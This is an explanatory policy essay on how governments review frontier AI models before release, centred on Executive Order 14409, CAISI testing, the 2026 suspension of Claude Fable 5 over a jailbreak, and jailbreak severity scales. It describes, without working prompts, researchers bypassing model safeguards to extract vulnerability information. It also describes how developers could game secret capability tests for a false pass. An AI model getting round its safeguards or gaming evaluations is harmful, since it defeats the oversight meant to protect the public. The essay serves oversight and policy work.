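# Pass criteria for government pre-deployment review of frontier AI models

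## Government review before release: what it is and where it stands

In a pre-deployment review, a government, or someone acting for it, examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer releases it. The models reviewed are frontier models, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counts as frontier this year will soon look ordinary. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, dismisses the term as jargon with a "sketchy origin story". Because the term has no fixed boundary, anyone who writes rules for frontier models has to define them, usually by the computing power used in training or by what the model can do.

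A review is a gate if its outcome can legally stop or delay a release. In most countries, drug approval is a gate because a company may not sell a drug without the regulator's consent. A government laboratory may also test a model before deployment and send its findings to ministers and the developer, but this review is not a gate if the developer may release the model regardless of the findings. An informal request from officials does not make a review a gate either, even if the developer complies by holding the model back. Such a request can be as effective as an order, but it leaves the developer with no formal decision to appeal.

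Governments now test some of the most capable models before release. They rarely state what a model has to show in order to pass.

### The parts of a pass criterion

A pass criterion is a stated rule that links test conditions, a result and a consequence for release. Public examples are scarce, so the following one is invented. A reviewer switches off a model's safeguards, gives it standard hacking tools, and lets it make ten attempts to break into each of 20 simulated company networks. Each attempt is limited to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The developer may release the model to the public if the reviewer can be 95% confident that the model's true rate of complete takeover is below 10%. Otherwise, the developer may offer it only to vetted organisations until a second review.

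The rule has six elements, and any of them can be disputed. The first is the property measured, which here is the ability to take over a real company's network without human help. The test uses 20 simulated networks and a definition of complete takeover, so someone has to argue that results on the simulations predict what the model could do to a real network. The score may overstate what the model could do to a bank if nobody defends the simulated networks during the attack, or understate it if the networks contain only one kind of weakness.

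Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, further training or computing budget. In the example, the elicitation conditions are the missing safeguards, the hacking tools and the 50 million tokens. A tester who allowed only one million tokens might see the same model run out of tokens halfway through an attack and record a failure. Two honest laboratories can therefore report different scores for the same model, and a score is hard to interpret without its conditions. The conditions matter especially here because a model passes by doing badly, so a developer that wants to release it has no commercial reason to help testers draw out its full ability.

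The threshold is the 10%. It depends on how much harm a society will accept in return for the model's uses and on what attackers can already do without the model, so testing cannot determine it.

Reviewers also need a decision rule for judging a particular score against the threshold. Suppose the model succeeds in 14 of its 200 attempts, or 7%. It would pass if a reviewer simply compared 7% with the 10% threshold. But the invented rule requires 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 10%. With only 200 attempts, even if they are treated as independent of one another, the upper bound on that rate is between 10% and 11%, so the model fails.

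The last part of the criterion is the consequence, which here is release only to vetted organisations until a second review. A criterion needs some consequence, because otherwise the reviewer is only taking a measurement. A milder rule might require a warning to the developer, and a harsher one might impose a ban.

### Executive Order 14409

The main American text on pre-deployment review, Executive Order 14409, has some but not all of these elements. President Donald Trump signed the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register (2026) printed it three days later. Much of it is about defending government computers. Section 3, which deals with models before release, gave three departments 60 days to set up a scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals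 intelligence agency), and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

Section 3(a) tells these officials to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, which the order calls their "advanced cyber capabilities". The officials must also determine a threshold, meaning how capable a model has to be before the government labels it a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn how the government rated its model (Breaking Defense, 2026).

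The section then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the director of CISA. It is unclear what this determination covers. Grammatically, the phrase refers to the threshold, so the NSA director would set it. Merve Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as also covering the final decision on each model. Officials will probably work that way, but elsewhere the text has developers ask only "the Federal Government" whether a model meets the designation, without naming an official.

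Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework that the same officials must design with developers. A developer could use the framework to find out whether a model in development meets the designation. The developer could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government could choose those partners together, and the partners would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

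The 30 days are a maximum and precede the release to trusted partners. The order sets no minimum time between that release and the public one. The administration finished the framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns.

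Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to an argument in Just Security, the clause gave up no presidential power, because the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. The clause also limits only what officials may base on section 3, and section 5(a) preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws.

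Set against the six elements, the order looks like this:

| Element | The invented criterion | Section 3 of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Property measured | Ability to take over a company network | "Advanced cyber capabilities", with no definition |
| Test | 20 simulated networks | A classified benchmarking process |
| Elicitation conditions | Safeguards off, standard tools, 50 million tokens per attempt | None stated |
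| Threshold | 10% rate of complete takeover | Left to officials |
| Decision rule | 95% confidence that the true rate is below the threshold | None stated, beyond a determination after consultation |
| Consequence | Vetted organisations only, until a second review | A label, and an invitation to give early access |

The order establishes a designation but sets no standard for passing. Developers can still release models above the threshold, so exceeding it does not count as failing. A model below the threshold is one that officials do not consider unusually capable at hacking. It might still help someone make a pathogen, a danger the benchmark does not cover.

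*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". It lists three ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

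Commentators disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense, objected that a developer cannot opt out of the label. He is right about the text, but the NSA can hardly benchmark an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over, so his objection applies most clearly to models already on the market. Ropes & Gray expects informal pressure to build gradually on companies that stay out as their competitors join. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) goes furthest and calls the framework voluntary "in name only", which would make it a gate in practice, though not in law, under the definition above.

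NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes section 3 as the foundation of a mandatory regime because it gives the government a benchmark for detecting when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If the benchmark works, it would provide the measurement such a regime needs. The regime would also need a decision rule and a consequence, and a legislature would have to take a position on both.

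### Testing by agreement

Federal testing of frontier models began before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities.

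CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, and the announcement gives no breakdown, so the number of pre-deployment reviews could be much smaller than 40. Experts from other agencies may take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

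Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or absent safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or running a separate program, called a classifier, to block dangerous exchanges. Reducing or removing them helps testers measure what a model can do. An ordinary commercial model may refuse a request to attack a network, and the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have carried out the attack.

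The result then describes a model that the public will never use. If the stripped version takes control of 30% of the simulated networks and the commercial version 1%, the 30% matters to someone worried about theft of the model or users getting past its refusals, while the 1% matters to someone who wants to know what an ordinary customer could do with it on the first day. A pass criterion has to specify which version counts, and CAISI's announcement doesn't. CAISI didn't need to specify one, because the agreements' stated purposes are to share information, prompt voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear understanding of what the models can do, none of which requires a verdict.

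Since May, the center has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, it has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, in some cases before release, and publishes some of the results. Its annual budget is about eight times the American center's $10 million. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers under the Act and can demand documents and evaluate models itself.

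### Who answers to whom

People often complain that these arrangements lack accountability, a word that can mean almost any good quality in a public body. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined it narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) so that one could check whether it was present. He was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition also works well elsewhere. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

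The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation submits to a voluntary audit. The consequences can also be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may report to a parliament that can. But consequences must be possible, because without them, Bovens argues, the actor is only supplying information. Publishing documents is not enough either, because it does not ensure that any particular body will examine them and ask questions.

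Bovens also limits accountability to answering for past conduct. Steering what an actor will do next is control, a broader category. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement, keeps this view but allows that a forum may monitor conduct as it happens. Deciding whether a developer may release a model is therefore control. The developer can still answer for how it has built and tested the model, and the reviewer can answer for its decision once it has made one.

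The first actor to consider is the developer, with CAISI as the forum it answers to. The developer hands over a model, and CAISI's testers evaluate it and reach a view. The developer's obligation is self-imposed. Consequences are the weak point, because CAISI has announced no power to impose them, and when it does not publish its findings, customers and investors cannot impose them either. Other parts of the government might act on what they hear, but an outsider cannot verify this. The position is much the same under Executive Order 14409, except that the NSA is the forum and the likeliest sanction is the pressure that Ropes & Gray describe.

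According to Hickok, almost nobody can make the director of the NSA explain why one model is above the threshold and another below it. She notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (the auditor that works for Congress), and provides no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

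Hickok lists what the order omits, but those omissions do not remove powers that exist elsewhere. Congress can hold hearings whether or not an executive order mentions them, and in August it began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its assessments, according to ABC News. Section 5(c) also preserves any claim a developer may have under a statute. So there are forums for holding officials to account, but the people using them lack the information to ask good questions, and a developer that does not know the threshold would struggle to argue that an official misapplied it.

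Another difficulty is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When many officials handle a decision, an outsider cannot tell who was responsible for it. Section 3 only partly avoids this. One named official makes the determination, but three departments jointly produce the benchmark behind it, in consultation with several others. If the benchmark measured the wrong thing, each could blame the others.

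The most recent federal step adds oversight within the companies. In September 2026, leading developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House on policing themselves. At a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027. A company's board can impose consequences on its staff, but it answers to shareholders, and the company chooses and pays the auditor.

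A competent review is also accountable if officials must explain their decisions against known standards to someone who can question and correct them. Bovens's definition does not require known standards, though he does remark that accountability to courts is the least ambiguous kind because courts judge by detailed legal rules. Without a pass criterion, an overseer can ask whether officials followed their procedure, but very little about whether they were right.

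There are four main views of how a government should judge a model before release. Some people want to keep tests and thresholds classified, so that adversaries cannot learn what the government can detect and developers cannot train their models to pass the tests. Others want mandatory approval, in which a legislature forbids the release of certain models until a regulator has cleared them under published rules. A third group wants the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its model is acceptably safe for a stated use, and a reviewer to judge that argument. A fourth group wants the government to test models and report what it finds, without the power to block a release.

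## The Claude Fable 5 suspension: a decision without published criteria

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. The department let them return 18 days later and published no criteria for either decision. The models were already available to customers when the department acted, so this was not a pre-deployment review. But Anthropic could not fully restore them without the department's consent, so officials had to decide whether the models were safe enough to release, as they would in a pre-deployment review. They did so without having said in advance what the developer must show.

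### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Governments had examined Fable 5 before the launch. By Anthropic's account, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations joined its own staff in attacking the safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards across a wide range of requests. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's own documentation as showing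 that UK AISI had a jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and in longer automated tasks within days. When the trouble started, Anthropic could cite the hours of testing but no official verdict.

At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the department. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, although an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether merely using Fable 5 counts. Anthropic could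 not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Two weeks of negotiation followed. Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with the government's security concerns, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for a report in Fortune (2026). A developer cannot test its model against that condition.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and a list of approved organisations. The list included major American firms and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the export control term for the risk that a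 product reaches someone other than the approved user. He also wrote that he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place and that he could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This suggests that the department was judging the recipients at least as much as the model.

Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic said it was still working with the government to widen that group, so access to Mythos 5 still depended on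 official approval even though the licence requirement had ended.

### What the parties said

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his first letter, though he cited laws allowing export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. Anthropic is an interested party because it had two products offline and had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier. Bloomberg's reading of the letter supports Anthropic's complaint about the missing reasons, but only the people in the conversations know how much officials told the company aloud.

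The concern came from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities, including one demonstration of an exploit. The administration described the source only as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNN named Amazon, according to NDTV Profit (2026), and Anthropic later confirmed it. CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

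Anthropic called the finding minor. It said that the vulnerabilities were already known, that weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 could also identify them, and that every model it tried, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. According to Axios, the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Both accounts could be true, because a developer that considers a finding minor won't hurry to fix it, and officials who consider it serious will see the delay as negligence.

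Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the fullest official explanation at a House hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, and denied that it rested on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing center. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said a letter of this type did not require such a review.

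According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the suspension. But the summary comes from Anthropic, whose model was being tested, and safeguards can be strong in general while missing the one thing officials are worried about.

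Anthropic also argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had inferred that standard from the order, and no official had stated it, so the department could reply that it had applied a different rule.

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic about the jailbreak and called the American response outsized, but acknowledged "very limited knowledge of the specifics". *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, questioned whether it was wise to intervene at all and said any intervention should follow a predictable process. It disclosed that the company's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

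The administration's complaint about Anthropic's response fits a pattern that outside testers describe. Adam Gleave and a co-author write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. His experience gives officials a reason not to let the developer judge whether Amazon's finding was serious, though it doesn't settle that question.

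### The six elements, twice

Officials decided to suspend Claude Fable 5 and later to restore it. The table compares what the public knew about each decision with the six elements of a pass criterion.

| Element | Suspension, June 12 | Restoration, June 26 to July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Property measured | Not stated in the letter; officials later spoke of a jailbreak | "Diversion risks" for Mythos 5; nothing comparable for Fable 5 |
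| Test | An unpublished report by Amazon researchers | CAISI tests of the safeguards, known from Anthropic's account |
| Elicitation conditions | None | None |
| Threshold | None | None |
| Decision rule | None | The secretary's judgement that safeguards were "appropriate" |
| Consequence | A licence requirement, with penalties | No licence requirement |

On both occasions, only the consequence was clear. Lutnick announced the second decision in a post saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" suggests a review that the model had to pass, but he did not say what the analysis had measured or what result had led to the approval.

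Without a criterion, nobody outside the government could check whether it treated similar models alike. CNAS reports that in April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Other things equal, a universal jailbreak is worse than the narrow one Anthropic described, yet no export order followed. CNAS calls the June directive the first use of these powers against an AI model. The difference may have been justified, since the model underlying Fable 5 is better at hacking and OpenAI may have fixed its problem quickly. It is also possible that officials were just less alarmed in April.

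Another possible explanation for the June order is an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it declined to supply a model without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nothing public shows that this dispute influenced the order, but with a stated criterion the department could have shown that it didn't.

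### What Anthropic agreed to

The technical remedy was a new classifier, trained with the government's involvement. By Anthropic's count, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes it as a single filter aimed at one technique. Officials never said that they had required 99%, or any other figure, as a passing score.

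The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and each such block is a false fail for that request. Some users complained within days. Anthropic passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the fix removed an embarrassment but did little to limit what an attacker could do.

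Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
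- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, which makes the commitments sound like conditions. Anthropic describes them more loosely, as a mix of existing work and new proposals. None of them sets a test result that a future model must achieve. The early-access promise depends on whether a model "materially" advances the frontier, and Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement who decides whether a model does.

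The commitments closely resemble the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days before the suspension. Developers may still decline to take part. But Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the committee at the July hearing that any company tempted to ignore the order's process had now seen that his bureau could restrict the spread of its models.

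### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the problem on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, which left governments with no standard for when to act. In early July it published a draft severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the design to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

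The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 goes to expert-level output, or to help that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
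- **Breadth** is the range of targets and tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to mount a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets 0.

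The reviewer adds the four scores to get an initial level. A reviewer may raise that level if the rubric seems to understate the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon, but may never lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring ends and it is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic does not explain whether a reviewer could still raise that level.

The published worked example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have produced a large capability gain, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then, and the severity would also have been high. The same jailbreak today rates CJS-0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. At the other extreme, a publicly shared prompt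 that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

The moving baseline makes sense for measuring what one jailbreak adds. It also means each developer's releases lower the scores of jailbreaks found in other developers' models. If all the leading models improved together, attackers could be far better equipped than a year earlier while each new jailbreak still scored near zero.

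### Would two reviewers agree?

Two reviewers could apply the same rubric to the Amazon finding and reach very different scores. On Anthropic's facts, other models could do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 did, so the capability gain is zero and the finding that led to two models going offline rates CJS-0. An official might agree that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were easy ones but reach a much higher score by considering what the same technique would extract from Fable 5 on harder software, where weaker models fail. Anthropic defines capability gain partly by the output and partly by the capabilities the jailbreak unblocks, so each reviewer could defend his score from the text.

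Breadth has a similar weakness because the draft sets no minimum testing effort, and a reviewer who tries a technique on five tasks will usually find fewer successes than one who tries it on 500. A technique scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once somebody posts it online. Two reviewers who agree on every axis may still assign different final levels if one of them decides to raise the level.

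None of this proves that reviewers would disagree often. Testing that would require giving the same reports to independent reviewers and comparing their scores, and Anthropic's draft describes no such test. The nearest evidence concerns a different scale. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action that an AI agent took during an attack, from L0 for a harmless run to L6 for a chain of increasingly severe steps. The researchers used fixed rules to compute grades from logs of the agent's actions, then had a panel of leading AI models grade the same logs. The panel's grades put the runs in nearly the same order as the computed ones, but the models shared a weakness in recognizing the escalating chains.

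That result is encouraging about whether reviewers can agree, but less so about whether their scores are accurate, since reviewers who miss the same thing will agree on the wrong score. The case was also easier than Anthropic's. The judges had a complete log and did not need to ask what other tools an attacker might have used, which was the point in dispute over Fable 5.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, published a later version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which narrows some of the gaps. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four axes very similar to the earlier ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the top score for capability gain now means the jailbroken model performs about as well as the same model without safeguards. Two laboratories could run that comparison and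 check each other's results. The top score for scope requires success in at least two unrelated kinds of attack. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Both scales rate jailbreaks, but neither specifies the level at which a government should suspend a model or block its release. Anthropic says that for the most severe class, it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

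### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its own proposal, by Ben Hayum, on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Under the proposal, the government would make the first assessment. CAISI and the NSA would run a standing process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other developers' models, rate its severity, inform the rest of the government, and authorise public disclosure when that is safe. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

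CAISI could have tried the attack on other models before anyone sent a letter. That would have addressed the main factual dispute of June, which was whether Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit. Officials might still have suspended Fable 5 after seeing the result.

Hayum's four axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three roughly match Anthropic's: universality is breadth, unlocks is the danger of what the model provides, and diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. The new axis, depth, separates a jailbreak that works for one question from one that keeps working through a long conversation or a long automated task. This difference matters a good deal for a model that can carry out an attack by itself. Hayum gives no scores for the axes and no rule for combining them, so reviewers would have even more room to disagree than under Anthropic's draft.

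Hayum is more specific about responses, which range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access. The options in between are broader repairs to the safeguards and limiting access to users with a verified identity. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. Hayum says the response should match the severity, but he does not say which response fits which level. His process would therefore produce better findings, but the decision would still depend on the judgement of whoever held the power to suspend.

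### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was restricting its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only a small group of government-approved customers could use it at first. OpenAI said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", and Axios reported that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

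This review came before general release, but it rested on an informal request, so OpenAI did not formally have to pass it to release the model, though it had just seen a competitor lose two products because of a letter. OpenAI could not have used the CJS scale or the CNAS process to work out what it had to show, since both start from a reported jailbreak and the public accounts of the request mention none. It needed a criterion for the model itself. The framework under the executive order might have supplied one, but it was still unfinished.

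## The case for secret tests and thresholds, and what can still be published

The framework that might have given OpenAI the pass criteria for GPT-5.6 was ready by August 1, 2026, about three weeks after the model's wide release. The White House then chose not to publish it. This kind of review needs some secrecy, because a hacking test soon stops measuring much once everyone has read it. But officials can decide separately whether to publish each part of a review, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some parts than for others.

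### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so people outside the industry had expected to read it. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

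The next day, White House staff took a selected group of companies through the text. Outsiders know its contents only from people briefed on the meetings, several of whom spoke to Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026). By their account, the framework covers a model if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Several officials, not a single office, conduct the review. During the 30 days, the models sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) quotes one source summing up the final text's definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". It adds that companies could not scan or photograph the text, so even developers that have seen it must rely on memory.

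If these accounts are complete, a developer reading the framework would learn how to hand over a model but not what result would count against it. The tests and the threshold are the sensitive material, and they belong to the separate classified process. The framework is therefore one of the harder parts of the scheme to justify keeping secret.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group complains that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, and to which customers, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents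 despite an agreement with the group in September.

The details of the refusal come from *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), in which the small news site Bot Mutiny summarizes the government's letter of October 30. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), writing for all the defendants, withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". For that document, the office cited exemptions for national security, information protected by a 2015 cybersecurity law, and privileged communications within the government.

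The national security exemption applies only to classified information, but the official's remark in August seemed to be about an unclassified document. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been imprecise. If the text was already classified on August 4, only company staff with security clearances should have seen it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

No part of the text appears to have become public by early December. On December 3 the White House issued a statement about implementing the September accord, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Standard. But the accord is a separate, one-page agreement on self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The lawsuit has produced a list of 30 records, 28 of which are messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access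 to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

### What secrecy protects

Officials have said little publicly about why the review needs secrecy. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports a White House position that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the information should be classified. The best reasons for secrecy come mostly from people who build tests or write about them.

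One reason to keep tests secret is contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so a test question posted online may end up in the training data, and the model can then recall the answer instead of working it out. Max Fenkell, head of policy at the testing company Scale AI, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments should have their own. Scale sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but NIST, which has no such interest, gives the same reason for keeping its own test data from developers.

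In a review of dangerous capabilities, a model passes by doing badly. A model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is, so contamination is likely to cause a false fail, which no developer wants. Deliberate gaming is more worrying, because a developer that knows the items can get a false pass by training its model to fail those particular tasks, or by building a classifier that blocks them, while leaving the underlying ability intact.

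Some tests are also dangerous to publish. To grade whether a model can help a novice make a nerve agent, examiners need the correct steps written down. The answer key for a hacking test may include a working attack, and if it exploits a real flaw that nobody has repaired, readers could use it.

A third concern is that a rival state could infer from published tests what reviewers don't check. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* calls this the strongest argument available to the administration, since a published framework "tells sophisticated adversaries what is checked and what is not". If the published tests covered only office networks, an adversary might conclude that nobody was checking whether American models could attack power stations, and try to use them for that. The Next Web adds that the administration has not made this argument publicly.

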